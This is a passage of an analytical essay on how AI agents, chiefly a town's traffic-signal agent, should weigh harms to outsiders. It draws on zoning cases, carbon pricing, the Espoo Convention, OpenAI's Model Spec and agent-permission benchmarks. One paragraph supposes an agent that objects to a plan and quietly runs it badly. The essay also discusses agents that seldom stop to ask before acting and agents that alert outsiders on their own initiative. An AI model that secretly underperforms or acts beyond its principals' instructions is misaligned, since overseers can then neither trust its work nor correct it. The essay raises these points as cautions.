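A limit on the harm each agent may cause does not cap their combined harm, which grows with the number of agents. Suppose 1,000 agents in the region each adopt a plan that saves their own town 100 hours a week but delays outsiders by 140. Each agent stays within a limit of 150 hours, but together they cause 140,000 hours of delay and save 100,000, so the region loses 40,000 hours a week. An agent that counted everyone equally would have rejected its plan, because the plan causes more delay than it saves.

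How bad this is depends partly on who bears it. Spread over a million drivers, 140,000 hours a week is about eight minutes each. If the same 5,000 commuters bear all of it, each loses 28 hours a week, even though no single agent's contribution looks serious. The total could also exceed the sum of the agents' separate effects, because on a road near capacity the tenth extra queue can add far more delay than the first.

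The obvious reply is to limit the total harm. The International Court of Justice has said that states' duty to prevent significant harm covers harm from the combined acts of many states and companies, even when nobody can work out one state's share. It rejected some states' argument that the duty covers only direct harm across a border, and so excludes climate change, which builds up from emissions everywhere. States must therefore assess the cumulative effects of what they allow, and an activity that is insignificant by itself can still fall under the duty.

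A regional authority might cap the time outsiders lose to all 1,000 agents at 50,000 hours a week. Equal shares would limit each agent to 50 hours a week, which rules out even plan B. This would block some good plans, because a town with much to gain would get the same share as one with no use for it. The authority could let towns trade their shares, but outside harm would then have a price, and the limit would start to work like a weight.

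A limit on total harm also needs somebody who can set it and divide it up, and climate policy is not an encouraging precedent. Under the Kyoto Protocol, certain countries accepted numerical targets for 2008–2012 and 2013–2020, but the parties have agreed on none since. The Paris Agreement sets a collective goal for global temperature and lets each country propose its own contribution. The Court held that the contributions must together be capable of meeting the goal, but it did not say how much any one country had to contribute.

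AI agents may be easier to coordinate than countries in one respect. If all 1,000 are copies of one company's product, the company knows roughly how many there are and can lower the limit in every copy at once. It could do so before any regional authority existed, but it would be deciding how much delay outsiders must put up with, which none of the towns appointed it to do.

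## The case for counting outside harms alongside local benefits

An agent that weighs outside harm against local benefit would reject the plan that the 1,000 agents adopted if the weight on outside harm, *w*, were high enough. Nobody would then have to set or divide up a regional cap. The council would still have to choose *w*, and people who agree that outsiders count can disagree about how much.

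### Full weight or a discount

The argument for giving outside harms full weight is that a harm is just as bad for someone who lives outside the jurisdiction. If a plan would make a driver lose an hour in traffic, that is as good a reason against it when the driver lives one street outside the town as when the driver lives in it.

The argument for discounting harms to outsiders starts from special obligations, which people owe to some others because of a relationship or a promise. Residents pay for the signals, obey the council's rules, and elected the council to look after them. A council that gave a stranger's convenience the same weight as theirs would arguably betray their trust. Goodin derives such duties from general ones, while other philosophers treat them as basic, like a parent's duty to a child. On either view, harm to outsiders still carries some weight, because a promise to one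 person does not reduce another person's loss.

This puts *w* between 0 and 1 but does not fix a number. One way to judge a proposed weight is by what it permits. At one half, a plan passes as long as outsiders lose less than two hours for each hour residents gain. The plan the 1,000 agents adopted saves residents 100 hours and takes 140 from outsiders. It passes at any weight below 5/7, so a council that wants to stop harm of that kind can't discount outsiders by much.

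A council that accepts Goodin's distinction between helping outsiders and not hurting them could use two weights, say 0 for outside benefits and 1 for outside harms. The signal agent would then score plan A at −400, plan B at 700 and plan C at 600, and choose B. The region would gain 700 hours a week instead of the 800 from plan C, because the agent ignores the 200 hours that C would save next door.

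### Zoning for a whole region

Two American courts have told towns to consider outsiders when deciding what people may build. In April 1972, voters in Livermore, in the San Francisco Bay Area, stopped all new housing permits until the city's schools, sewage treatment and water supply met certain standards. A builders' association sued, and a trial court blocked the measure.

California's courts upheld local land-use restrictions that were reasonably related to the public welfare, and had mostly considered only the welfare of the town's own residents. In *Associated Home Builders etc., Inc. v. City of Livermore* (1976), Justice Tobriner wrote that when a restriction significantly affected people who had no vote and no representative on the council, courts had to consider the welfare of everyone significantly affected. In this case, that might mean a whole metropolitan region.

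Tobriner also explained how a trial court should apply the test. It should first forecast the measure's effect and how long it would last, which meant finding out how far the schools and sewers fell short and when they would be improved. It should then identify the competing interests, such as residents' wish for clean air and outsiders' need for homes, and decide whether the measure reasonably accommodated them.

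An agent could follow the same steps, but the test gives a council wide discretion. The challenger has to produce the evidence, and the city wins if the matter is "fairly debatable". The builders had shown neither how long the ban would last nor how bad the housing shortage was, so the court lifted the block on the measure and left the question for a trial. Justice Mosk, dissenting, thought the answer was already clear. He argued that the ban could last for decades, because the measure set no dates and residents had no reason to pay for sewers that would let newcomers in. An agent that forecasts harm should be as careful about any "temporary" restriction that ends only when its beneficiaries choose to end it.

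New Jersey's highest court had gone further the year before. The township of Mount Laurel reserved 29% of its land for industry, most of it unused, and its general zoning rules allowed only detached single-family houses. It aimed to keep property taxes down, since fewer schoolchildren meant lower school costs. The township openly defended this policy as serving its residents' financial interest, which amounts to a local mandate with *w* at zero.

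Justice Hall rejected that defence in *Southern Burlington County N.A.A.C.P. v. Township of Mount Laurel* (1975). A town exercises the zoning power only as the state's delegate, so when its rules have a substantial effect outside its borders, it must also serve the welfare of the state's citizens there. The court required every developing town to make room for at least its fair share of the region's need for low- and moderate-cost housing. If challengers showed that a town had not done so, the town bore a "heavy" burden of justifying its conduct.

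Hall's reasoning fits the town's signal agent well, because the agent uses powers the council got from the state, but it does not fit an agent that spends a private buyer's own money on a car. His reasoning also extends only to the state line. The court defined Mount Laurel's region as parts of three New Jersey counties within a semicircle around Camden, although Philadelphia lay just across the river.

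### The price of a ton of carbon

US agencies have also had to choose whether to count harm outside their jurisdiction when assessing carbon emissions, which do most of their damage abroad. The *social cost of carbon* is the dollar value of the damage from one more ton of carbon dioxide. As Kopits, Kraynak and colleagues (2025) explain in *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States*, economists model the economy, the climate and the resulting damage twice, adding a small pulse of emissions the second time. They discount future damage to its present value, then divide the difference between the two results by the tons added.

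The first three rows below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025), a briefing for Congress. The last row comes from the October 2026 revision of the paper by Kopits and colleagues, most of whom work at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

| Estimate | Whose losses count | Discount rate | Dollars per ton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal working group, 2010, for 2030 emissions | The world's | 2.5% | 50 |
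| EPA, 2019, in a rule on power plants | Americans' | 7% to 3% | 1 to 8 |
| EPA, 2023, for 2030 emissions | The world's | 2.5% to 1.5% | 140 to 380 |
| Kopits and colleagues, for 2030 emissions | Americans' | 2% | 46 to 99 |

Counting harms abroad explains only part of the gap between $1 and $380, because a 7% discount rate shrinks losses far in the future to very little. Using a 2% rate throughout gives a closer comparison. At that rate, *EPA Values for the social cost of greenhouse gases* lists a global figure of $230 for 2030 emissions. The American range is $46 to $99 when it includes lost output and deaths from temperature and wildfire smoke, and $10 to $65 for lost output alone.

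Suppose a regulation would cost $150 for every ton it avoided. That is more than the American estimates of the damage per ton but less than the global estimate of $230. If we treat the rest of the $230 as foreigners' losses and give them a weight of *w*, the regulation's benefits exceed its cost once *w* passes a threshold between 0.39 and 0.57, depending on which American estimate is right. This range is rough because the estimates come from different models and the American ones leave out many kinds of damage.

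According to the Congressional Research Service, supporters of the global figure argue that damage abroad also affects Americans and that counting it may persuade other countries to cut emissions that harm the United States. Both arguments appeal to American self-interest, so they justify counting a foreigner's loss only as far as doing so eventually helps Americans, which may be well short of full weight. Supporters of the domestic figure want federal analysis to focus on effects at home, and they doubt that other countries would fully reciprocate.

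The official scope has changed with the presidency. The working group's 2010 estimates were global, the first Trump administration's were domestic, and the Biden administration returned to global ones. The Institute for Policy Integrity notes that a federal court rejected the domestic values. In January 2025, President Trump withdrew the working group's estimates. That May, Jeffrey Clark, the acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, told agencies to consider only domestic effects unless the law required more. Clark's *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (2025) also told agencies that must count emissions not to put a dollar value on them, because the uncertainties were too great.

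In February 2026 the EPA withdrew its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, along with the vehicle standards that rested on it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026) reports. The agency's analysis left out climate costs altogether, on the ground that the repeal would change temperatures by less than the uncertainty in the estimates. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* replies that small changes from many policies can add up to a large one, which is also what happened with the 1,000 signal agents. Federal policy has thus moved from counting foreigners' losses in full to putting no price on climate damage even when Americans suffer it. States can still make their own choice. In October 2026 Virginia's governor released an energy plan that refers to the social cost of carbon, according to Pope (2026), in *What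 exactly is the "social cost" of carbon emissions?*

### One model on both sides

A court or an agency usually decides for one side of a boundary, but a company that sells AI agents may in effect be deciding for both. Suppose the neighbouring town buys the same signal agent and chooses from the same plans, and all the outside effects of each town's plan fall on the other. The table shows how many hours a week people in the first town gain or lose.

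| First town's plan | Neighbour picks A | Neighbour picks C |
|---|---|---|
| A | −400 | 1,200 |
| C | −800 | 800 |

Each town does 400 hours better with plan A than with plan C, whatever its neighbour does. Two agents with *w* at 0 therefore both pick A, and each town ends up 400 hours worse off than under its old signals. If both agents have *w* at 1, they pick C and each town gains 800 hours. Because both agents follow the same rule, the company cannot defend a weight of zero by pointing to the 1,200 hours one town would gain if its agent picked A and the other picked C. The company should judge a rule by what happens when every copy follows it, and a weight of zero then leaves even the agents' own clients worse off.

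Fosgerau and Weibull (2026), in *Moral Consumers and the Environment*, give this test a mathematical form. They model a shopper deciding whether to buy something that pollutes. She judges her rule for buying by what she would get if a share κ (kappa) of other shoppers followed it too. She does not expect them to copy her; κ, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how moral she is. If *n* people share the harm *z* from each purchase equally, she bears *z*/*n* of the harm from her own. Imagining that others follow the same rule adds κ*z*/*n* for each of the other *n* − 1 people. The total is close to κ*z* when *n* is large, so without a tax she buys only if the good is worth more to her than its price plus κ*z*.

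The same thought experiment can supply the signal agent's outside weight. Suppose the agent imagines that the neighbour's agent copies its plan with probability κ. Plan A saves the town 1,000 hours, but the town loses 1,400 if the neighbour copies the plan, so its score is 1,000 − 1,400κ. Plans B and C score 800 − 100κ and 600 + 200κ. Whatever the neighbour does when it doesn't copy the plan affects all three scores equally. These are the agent's original scores with κ in place of *w*, even though the agent has counted only its own residents' hours. Fosgerau and Weibull cite laboratory estimates that put the average κ at 0.13. An agent with that value would choose plan A, which scores highest when κ is below 2/13 (about 0.154).

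This result depends on the towns being able to harm each other. If queues can only spread downstream, the upstream agent can imagine its neighbour adopting plan A and find that its own residents lose nothing, so plan A scores 1,000 at every value of κ. Fosgerau and Weibull acknowledge the same limit in their model, where harm to animals or future generations counts only as far as the shoppers themselves mind it. The company could address this by judging the rule without knowing which town the agent will serve, so that the downstream town's 1,400 hours count as much as the upstream town's 1,000. But that assumes the impartial view instead of deriving it from each town's own interest. It also leaves out people whom no copy serves, unless the company deliberately includes them.

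In Fosgerau and Weibull's model, a decision-maker can also count the same harm twice. Suppose a purchase does $10 of harm and carries a $10 tax, which the government returns to the population. A shopper with κ at one half who doesn't know about the refund adds another $5 for the harm. She therefore turns down a good worth $12 more to her than it cost to make, although buying it would do only $10 of harm. A shopper who knows about the refund adds nothing. Similarly, if the town already compensates its neighbour fully for each hour of delay, its agent should not subtract that hour again.

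Counting only some outsiders can also be worse than counting none. If the pricing agents of two rival shops each give weight to the other shop's profits, both have less reason to cut prices, and their customers pay more.

### Comparing unlike losses

Hours of delay are easy to add up, but other harms and benefits are harder to combine. In Livermore, the court had to weigh crowded schools and dirty air against families' need for housing, and Justice Tobriner asked for a reasonable accommodation of these interests rather than a sum. Clark objects to pricing carbon partly because doing so means weighing highly uncertain dollar figures against more concrete costs and benefits.

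Converting everything into money can also introduce an unintended discount. Economists usually value climate damage at what the people affected would pay to avoid it. Poorer people can pay less, so the same injury may count for less in a poor town than in a rich one, even when *w* is 1.

But councils already compare unlike things within their own boundaries, such as a street's noise and its shops' trade, so the difficulty of comparing them is not a special reason to leave outsiders out. A rough comparison is often enough. For example, plan C beats plan A whenever an outsider's hour counts for more than a quarter of a resident's. If the ranking changes within the range of weights that reasonable people would accept, the agent cannot settle the matter by calculating more precisely.

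### Inflated claims

An agent that counts outsiders' losses gives outsiders a reason to exaggerate them. Suppose plan A saves residents 3,000 hours and costs outsiders 1,400. If the agent weighs both groups' hours equally (*w* = 1), plan A scores 1,600 and plan C scores 800. If the neighbouring council claims a loss of 2,300 hours and the agent believes it, plan A's score falls to 700 and the agent switches to plan C. Outsiders gain 1,600 hours from the lie, and residents lose 2,400.

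People can exploit a fixed limit in the same way. If the limit is 150 hours, claiming that plan B would make outsiders lose 151 hours rather than 100 rules it out completely, while in a sum the same claim lowers its score by at most 51 hours.

Discounting every claim by the same proportion would punish honest neighbours and encourage the others to inflate their figures further, so it is better to ask for evidence. Tobriner kept the burden of proof on the challenger throughout, whereas Hall shifted it to the town after an initial showing of harm. Hall's approach seems fairer when the town holds most of the data, such as data on how its own signals work.

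Economists have also devised a charge that removes the reason to lie. Anyone whose report changes the decision pays for the loss that the change causes everyone else. The neighbouring council would have to pay for 2,400 hours to gain 1,600, so it would do better to report the true figure. But the town cannot impose this charge on its neighbour without an agreement or a higher authority.

### Whom the agent works for

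If a small town is next to a large city, most of the people its signals affect may live elsewhere. With *w* at 1, the agent would adopt a plan that made residents lose 500 hours and saved commuters 600. Residents could fairly ask why they should lose time so that commuters can save it.

The council can prevent this without ignoring outsiders. It can restrict the agent to plans that leave residents at least as well off as they are now, and let the agent count everyone equally when choosing among those plans. The agent would then reject the commuters' plan but still prefer plan C to plan A. The Mount Laurel court set a similar limit when it required the township to meet only a fair share of the region's housing need.

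Even so, residents save 600 hours under plan C instead of 1,000, so the council may buy a rival agent with *w* at 0. If the neighbour's agent keeps to plan C, the town gains 400 hours a week from the switch and the neighbour loses 1,600. A company that voluntarily gave outsiders full weight could therefore lose customers to one that didn't. It would be in a stronger position if the law required every town's agent to count outsiders, much as the courts in California and New Jersey set one standard for all the towns in their states.

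## The case for reporting outside harms and letting people decide

A council that picks an outside weight or a harm limit settles hundreds of future cases with one number, before it has seen any of them. The agent could instead look for harm outside the town, tell the council what each plan would do and to whom, and wait for an answer. Looking for harm matters as much as reporting it, because the agent's detectors are all inside the town and it would otherwise find very little to report.

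People who hear about a conflict can also change the options. Under plan C, residents lose 400 hours a week and outsiders save 1,600, compared with plan A. The neighbouring council could offer something in return for plan C, such as longer green lights on a road the town's commuters use. Both sides would be better off than under plan A if the offer were worth more than 400 hours a week to the town and the neighbour gave up less than 1,600 to make it. The neighbours may resent giving something up to avoid a harm, but an agent that picks a plan itself, whatever weight it gives to outside harms, never finds out whether such a deal exists.

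Openness about the agent's own doubts matters too. If a signal agent objected to plan A and quietly ran it badly, the council would get worse traffic without knowing why, and the neighbours would have no record of the objection.

### Notice, assessment, consultation, decision

Governments adopted the *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context* (UN Economic Commission for Europe, 2015) in Espoo, Finland, in 1991. It sets out a procedure for projects such as oil refineries, large dams and motorways when they are likely to do significant harm in another country.

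The state planning the project must notify its neighbour as early as possible, and no later than it informs its own public. For the signal agent, this would mean reporting plan A before running it. But a state that wants its motorway has a reason to call the effects too small to report. The convention therefore lets a neighbour that has received no notice ask for talks. If the two states still disagree about whether significant harm is likely, either can put the question to an inquiry commission. Drivers outside the town would need a similar way to start the process, since they may notice the queue before the agent does.

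The next step is an assessment, which has to estimate the harm, explain the forecasting methods, identify gaps in knowledge and, where appropriate, describe reasonable alternatives, including doing nothing. The alternatives may matter most for an agent, because whoever picks the options for the report makes part of the decision. If the agent compared plan A only with the present timings, the council would not learn about plan C and would think it had to choose between a gain of 1,000 hours that harms the neighbours and no gain.

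The two states then consult each other about alternatives and ways to reduce the harm. People in the affected area must have the same chance to comment as people at home, and according to a UNECE leaflet, their comments and objections go to the authority that will decide. An agent can help with this step without taking it over, for instance by rerunning its forecast with the neighbour's traffic counts or working out the effects of a plan the neighbour proposes.

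The state where the project would be still makes the decision. It must take due account of the assessment, the comments and the consultation, and send its neighbour the decision and the reasons for it. The neighbour has no veto, so a council could follow every step and still order plan A. The states can also agree to monitor the project afterwards, and must consult again if they find significant harm. A signal agent could monitor its effects every week with little effort by comparing the actual queue with its forecast.

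The convention puts these duties on governments, so a builder is free to serve its client. The same division of duties could work for AI. The agent would prepare the report, and the council would be required to send it.

### Side effects in OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, ranks instructions by authority. *Root* rules come from OpenAI, and nobody using the model can override them. OpenAI's system messages rank next, followed by instructions from developers who build products on the model, then instructions from users. A *user-level* default holds until a developer or user explicitly changes it.

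In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) put a section called "Control and communicate side effects" at root level. The model should keep its actions in proportion to the task, prefer steps it can undo, and avoid "bad surprises", meaning lasting bad results that the user may not have meant to allow. For longer tasks, the model and the user agree on a scope that covers which side effects the user accepts and when the model must stop and ask. In one example, a user asks the model to delete old promotional emails and cancel unread newsletters. The model offers to archive the emails instead, and to show the user the newsletters before cancelling any.

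Most of the side effects that OpenAI lists, such as spending money or deleting files, affect the user. The section covers outsiders mainly in one phrase, which calls for approaches that are minimally disruptive "to the user, as well as non-users". Suppose the council asks the signal agent to save at least 600 hours. All three plans do that, so the 2025 rule favours plan C, which disrupts outsiders least. If the council asks for the largest possible saving, only plan A meets the request, and the rule gives the agent little reason to do more than mention the queue before starting.

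*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the changelog entry recording that this section became a user-level principle in October 2026. Mowshowitz regrets the change but reports the AI model Claude Opus's assessment that it makes no functional difference, given what users could already do.

That assessment seems about right when the user bears the loss, as when someone tells a model to delete their own files without checking. With outside harm, the council gives the permission but the neighbours lose the time. Under the 2025 rule, the council could accept a queue as part of the agreed scope, but it could not tell the agent to stop keeping disruption down. Now it can, and if it tells the agent to ignore effects beyond the town line, this principle no longer favours plan C, even when plan C meets the council's own target. By contrast, no client can waive the fire code in Anthropic's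 comparison of its model to a contractor.

Other parts of the new version still give outsiders some protection. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that OpenAI expanded its guidance on side effects and now asks the model to consider the foreseeable consequences of its actions and the circumstances of those affected. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) adds that OpenAI keeps firm limits only where people need them for protection, so an ordinary traffic queue probably wouldn't warrant one. Mowshowitz notes that one rule still at root level tells the model to treat side effects as real even when the task looks like a simulation, unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise.

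Outsiders cannot make the agent report the harms they suffer. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists OpenAI, developers and users as sources of instructions, which leaves out a driver in the next town. The company that builds the signal agent could help, because a developer's instructions outrank a user's. If it told the agent to report every plan that adds more than 50 hours a week to outsiders' travel time, a council using the agent could not switch the reports off. But the company could also switch them off for every council if it wanted to please its customers.

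### Whether agents stop to ask

Reporting also requires an agent that stops before it acts. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on 156 short scenarios in which the model could act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. The scenarios included 48 matched pairs designed to differ in one feature. One pair, for example, contrasted moving a file to the trash, where the user could recover it, with deleting it permanently.

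The models' behavior depended most on whether the user had requested the action. They acted 78 to 100 percentage points less often when the instruction no longer covered it. Making an action irreversible lowered the rate by 17 to 63 points. Whether other people would see the result had the smallest effect, ranging from a fall of about 17 points to a rise of about 2. This is discouraging, but it is only weak evidence about how models respond to outside harm, because people can see a result without being hurt by it.

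Pochampally then gave the models 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out with tools. Every model asked less often than it had when judging a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The experiment does not explain the drop, because the two versions differed in several ways, including that the tasks never mentioned permission. But the results suggest that a council should test an agent by giving it a queue, rather than rely on asking whether it would report one.

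Explicit rules worked far better. When a written policy settled whether to act or ask, the three models Pochampally tested averaged between 97% and 100% accuracy across the two kinds of case. A council would therefore do better to write "report any plan that delays outsiders by more than 50 hours a week" than "be considerate to the neighbours". However, those tests gave the models the facts that the rule depended on, while the signal agent has to estimate the delay to tell whether the rule applies.

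### A council that ignores the report

The council gains 1,000 hours a week from plan A and answers only to residents. It may read about the 1,400 hours lost next door and order the plan anyway, leaving the neighbours no better off than if the agent had ignored them. It might even tell the agent to stop looking for harms outside its jurisdiction.

A report still makes some difference, because the council can no longer say that it didn't know. A court or a regional authority could use the record later, and some councillors may not want to defend it in public. But all of this depends on somebody other than the council seeing the report. If only the council reads it, and the council gains from the plan, reporting is a weak protection and there also needs to be a limit that the council cannot waive alone. For example, the agent could report plans that would make outsiders lose up to 500 hours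 and leave the choice to the council, but run anything worse only if both councils agreed. This would give the neighbour a veto over the largest harms, which the Espoo Convention does not.

### Too many reports

If the agent retimes the signals every 15 minutes, it makes 672 changes a week, and no council will read a report on each one. OpenAI warned in the 2025 Model Spec that asking users to confirm trivial actions could train them to confirm everything. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) raises the same concern about constant approvals and proposes concentrating human attention on changes that are consequential and hard to reverse, cases of high uncertainty, and actions that affect people other than whoever delegated the task. Nearly every change to a signal near the town line affects such people, so the agent also needs a minimum level of harm below which it does not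 report a change.

A reporting threshold applied to each change separately would miss small harms that add up. If each of the 672 changes adds two hours of delay for outsiders, none looks worth reporting, but together they add 1,344 hours a week, almost as much as plan A. The agent should therefore keep a running total and report when the total passes the threshold. It could also ask the council to approve a general policy, such as never holding cars at the line for more than three minutes, and report only when it wants to depart from that policy. The council would then read a few reports a year, each about a choice it can make.

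### No time to wait

Reporting cannot entirely replace the other approaches, because some decisions leave no time for consultation. Suppose a crash closes a main road and the agent has two minutes to decide where to send the traffic. The council has to choose in advance a weight or a limit for outside harms in such emergencies. The agent can report afterwards, which may improve the next decision but does not help the drivers already delayed.

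Most of the agent's choices about regular timings are less urgent, but it has to run some plan while the council decides. If it runs plan A, the council gains from every week it delays its answer. Keeping the present timings makes nobody worse off, but both towns miss the savings from plan C. Plan C therefore looks like the best interim choice, and it also gives a council that prefers plan A a reason to reply quickly. Where no plan is better for both sides, the agent should prefer the one it can most easily undo.

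### When outsiders should hear too

Drivers who know about a queue can leave earlier or take another road, so telling them can reduce the harm even if the council won't change its mind. They can also correct the forecast and complain to their own council.

Public accounts of AI agents rarely describe anything like this. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about agents, 46 of them research papers. The table shows how many of the 63 clearly described each feature.

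| Feature | Documents, out of 63 |
|---|---|
| The tools through which the agent acts | 40 |
| Records of what it did | 37 |
| Effects on third parties | 30 |
| A check placed before consequential actions | 6 |
| A way to undo or repair the effects | 2 |
| A way to challenge an action and have it reviewed | 1 |

Only one of the 30 documents Shi and DiFranzo examined gave a clear way to challenge an action, and it was about contestable AI in general, not a working agent. They did not count how many documents provided for notice, but they found that those recognising effects on third parties usually offered those people no procedure. They chose documents with plenty of technical detail, one person did most of the coding, and companies may have controls they do not publish. Even so, an outsider looking for a way to object to an agent's action would find little help in these documents.

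How widely an agent should report an outside harm depends on who else can protect the outsiders. In the hospital, the emergency department's agent can report to the management that also runs the wards, and doesn't need to write to every patient. The car seller can refuse the deal, and the buyer's agent would betray its client if it disclosed the buyer's highest price to prevent an ordinary bargaining loss. The neighbouring town can neither overrule the signal agent nor opt out, so it has the strongest claim to be told about the harm before plan A starts.

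An agent should not send that notice on its own initiative. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec bars its models from whistleblowing and from pursuing goals that their instructions do not imply. If a user is in a dispute with a colleague, the model may advise the user but must not message the colleague itself. This restriction makes sense because an agent can misread a situation, and a principal who expects it to contact outsiders will tell it less. A law or a published council standing order avoids most of these problems because everyone knows beforehand what the agent will disclose.

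Confidentiality can still get in the way. Suppose a company's agent plans to send 200 lorries a night through a village to supply an unannounced depot. The villagers need to know about the lorries, but not about the depot's customers or what it will sell. Shi and DiFranzo similarly think affected people may need to know only which action involved them, on whose authority the agent acted, which organisation is responsible and how to seek a correction. The full record can stay with those entitled to see it.

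Sometimes describing the harm would reveal the secret, since a rival could guess a good deal from 200 lorries. The Espoo Convention allows states to withhold information under national laws that protect commercial secrets or national security, so the affected people could be told very little. A regulator bound to secrecy could read the full report and decide on the villagers' behalf. If there is no such regulator, the company could delay the lorries until it has announced the depot, or send them by a road with no houses on it.

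## Whether local decisions add up to a worse total: tariffs, currencies and prices

Nobody would need weights, limits or reports if agents that each served only their own side still produced a good result overall. Economists have studied this question for countries, whose governments answer to their own citizens and have no authority above them. Governments' separate decisions sometimes produce a good overall result, but their tariff decisions usually don't.

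### Why a country might tax its neighbours' goods

Joan Robinson's *Beggar-My-Neighbour Remedies for Unemployment* (1937) describes how a country in a slump can create jobs by exporting more and importing less. It can let its currency fall, cut wages, subsidise exports or restrict imports. But a trade surplus in one country means a deficit elsewhere, so the new jobs come largely at the expense of its neighbours, who then try the same remedies. Robinson, an economist, took the name from a card game in which players win by taking each other's cards.

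A tariff can also benefit a country in good times, if the country buys enough to affect the price. Suppose it imports 100 crates of coffee a week at $10 each, grows none, and imposes a tariff of $2 a crate. Exporters would lose too many sales if they kept their price, so they cut it to $9. Buyers now pay $11 and take 90 crates. The government collects $180, buyers are $95 worse off, and the country as a whole gains $85. Exporters lose $95, so the world is $10 poorer. Economists say the country has improved its *terms of trade*, the price of its exports relative to its imports.

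A small country can't do this. Exporters can sell their coffee elsewhere for $10, so the country's buyers pay the full $12 and buy only 80 crates. They lose $180 and the government collects $160, so the country is $20 worse off, and no one abroad is harmed.

The large country's tariff fails Rodrik's test because the country's gain comes from the $1 per crate that exporters lose. An agent setting the tariff would need an outside weight, *w*, of about 0.9 to prefer no tariff at all.

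### A game with two countries

Now suppose two large countries each choose between staying open and imposing a tariff. The home country's result comes first in each cell.

| Home country | Neighbour stays open | Neighbour imposes a tariff |
|---|---|---|
| Stays open | 10, 10 | 6, 12 |
| Imposes a tariff | 12, 6 | 7, 7 |

A country that cares only about its own result imposes a tariff whatever its neighbour does, because the tariff raises its result from 10 to 12 if the neighbour has no tariff and from 6 to 7 if the neighbour has one. Both countries reason this way and end up with 7, although both could have had 10 without tariffs. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A company that sold the same agent to both countries would be choosing between 7 and 10 for each client, as with the signal agents in two towns.

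Suppose the home country gives its neighbour's result a weight of *w*. As *w* rises, the home country's best reply to a tariff changes before its best reply to openness. If the neighbour imposes a tariff, staying open scores 6 + 12*w* and retaliating scores 7 + 7*w*, so openness is better once *w* is above 0.2. If the neighbour is open, staying open scores 10 + 10*w* and imposing a tariff scores 12 + 6*w*, so openness is better only when *w* is above 0.5.

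At weights between 0.2 and 0.5, each country wants to do the opposite of the other, so it stays open if its neighbour has a tariff and imposes a tariff if its neighbour is open. Two countries with a weight of 0.3 can therefore end up with one imposing a tariff and the other staying open. Together they get 18, which is better than the 14 they would get if both had tariffs, but the open country gets only 6. A country with a weight of 0.3 also does badly against a neighbour with a weight of zero. It stays open and gets 6, when it could have had 7 with a tariff, while the neighbour gets 12.

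Countries deal with each other repeatedly, however, so the threat of retaliation can deter a tariff just as a weight on the neighbour's losses would. Suppose the neighbour will stay open as long as the home country does, but will answer a tariff with a permanent one of its own. If the home country imposes a tariff, it gains 2 this year and loses 3 in every later year. Even with *w* at zero, it does better to stay open if it values each year at more than 40% of the year before.

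### What tariff wars cost

Ossa (2014), in *Trade Wars and Trade Talks with Data*, quantified such a game with a model of the world economy that has seven regions and 33 industries, fitted to the trade and tariffs of 2007. Ossa first calculated the tariffs that would raise each region's real income most if no other region responded, then let all the regions adjust their tariffs to one another's until none could gain by changing its own.

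*Making America great again?* (Ignatenko, Lashkaripour and colleagues, 2025) models the long-run effects of the tariffs President Trump announced in April 2025 across 194 countries. The table shows percentage changes in welfare. In Ossa's trade war, every region raises tariffs on every other, while in the other two rows countries retaliate only against the United States, by matching its tariffs.

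| Estimate | Imposer, no retaliation | Others, no retaliation | Imposer, with retaliation | Others, with retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ossa, average of seven regions | +2.2 | −0.7 | −2.4 | −2.4 |
| Ignatenko and colleagues, simplest model | +1.13 | −0.58 | −0.36 | −0.46 |
| Ignatenko and colleagues, several sectors that buy from one another | +0.60 | −1.38 | −1.02 | −0.71 |

In all three rows, as in the game, the imposer gains if it acts alone and loses if others respond. In the last two rows, retaliating also recovers some of the other countries' losses, so it is in their interest to retaliate even though everyone stays worse off than before.

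The sizes of these gains and losses are much less certain than the pattern. Ossa's estimate of the average loss from a trade war falls from 2.4% to 0.3% if buyers switch between suppliers about twice as readily. The American gain of 1.13% depends on using the tariff revenue to cut income taxes, and it disappears if the government returns the money as lump-sum payments instead.

The tariffs that took effect seem to have been worse for the United States than a well-chosen beggar-thy-neighbour policy. *Fiscal Limits to Protectionism* (Pujolas and Rossbach, 2026) compares the tariffs in force in January 2026 with those of 2016. If the 2026 tariffs stayed in place, they would cost the United States $97 billion a year without any retaliation and $110 billion with the retaliation that occurred. The rest of the world would lose $394 billion. One reason for the American loss is that the tariff on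 Chinese goods averaged 42%, which was so high that lowering it would have raised both American welfare and tariff revenue.

In their model, the best tariff for the United States would have been a uniform 15.7%, provided nobody retaliated. It would have gained the United States $21 billion and cost other countries $268 billion. An agent choosing between that tariff and the 2016 rates would reject the tariff if it gave foreign losses more than 0.08 times the weight of American gains. Much of the harm in trade policy may therefore come from measures whose domestic gains are so small, relative to the harm abroad, that even slight concern for outsiders would rule them out.

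Short-run estimates are smaller. Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal (2026), in *Tariffs in 2025*, found that the duties importers actually paid rose from 2.4% to 9.6% of import value during the year. Importers bore about 90% of the cost. The net effect on the United States was between a loss of 0.13% of GDP and a gain of 0.10%, depending on whether foreign exporters lowered their prices, which the researchers could not determine from the data. If every country had responded in kind, American real income would have fallen by 0.34%.

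Most countries did not retaliate with tariffs of their own. China did, but most American exports faced no new tariffs. The game does not predict this for countries with a weight of zero. The countries that did not retaliate may have feared further American tariffs, or expected the existing ones not to last. The Supreme Court did strike down many of the tariffs in February 2026.

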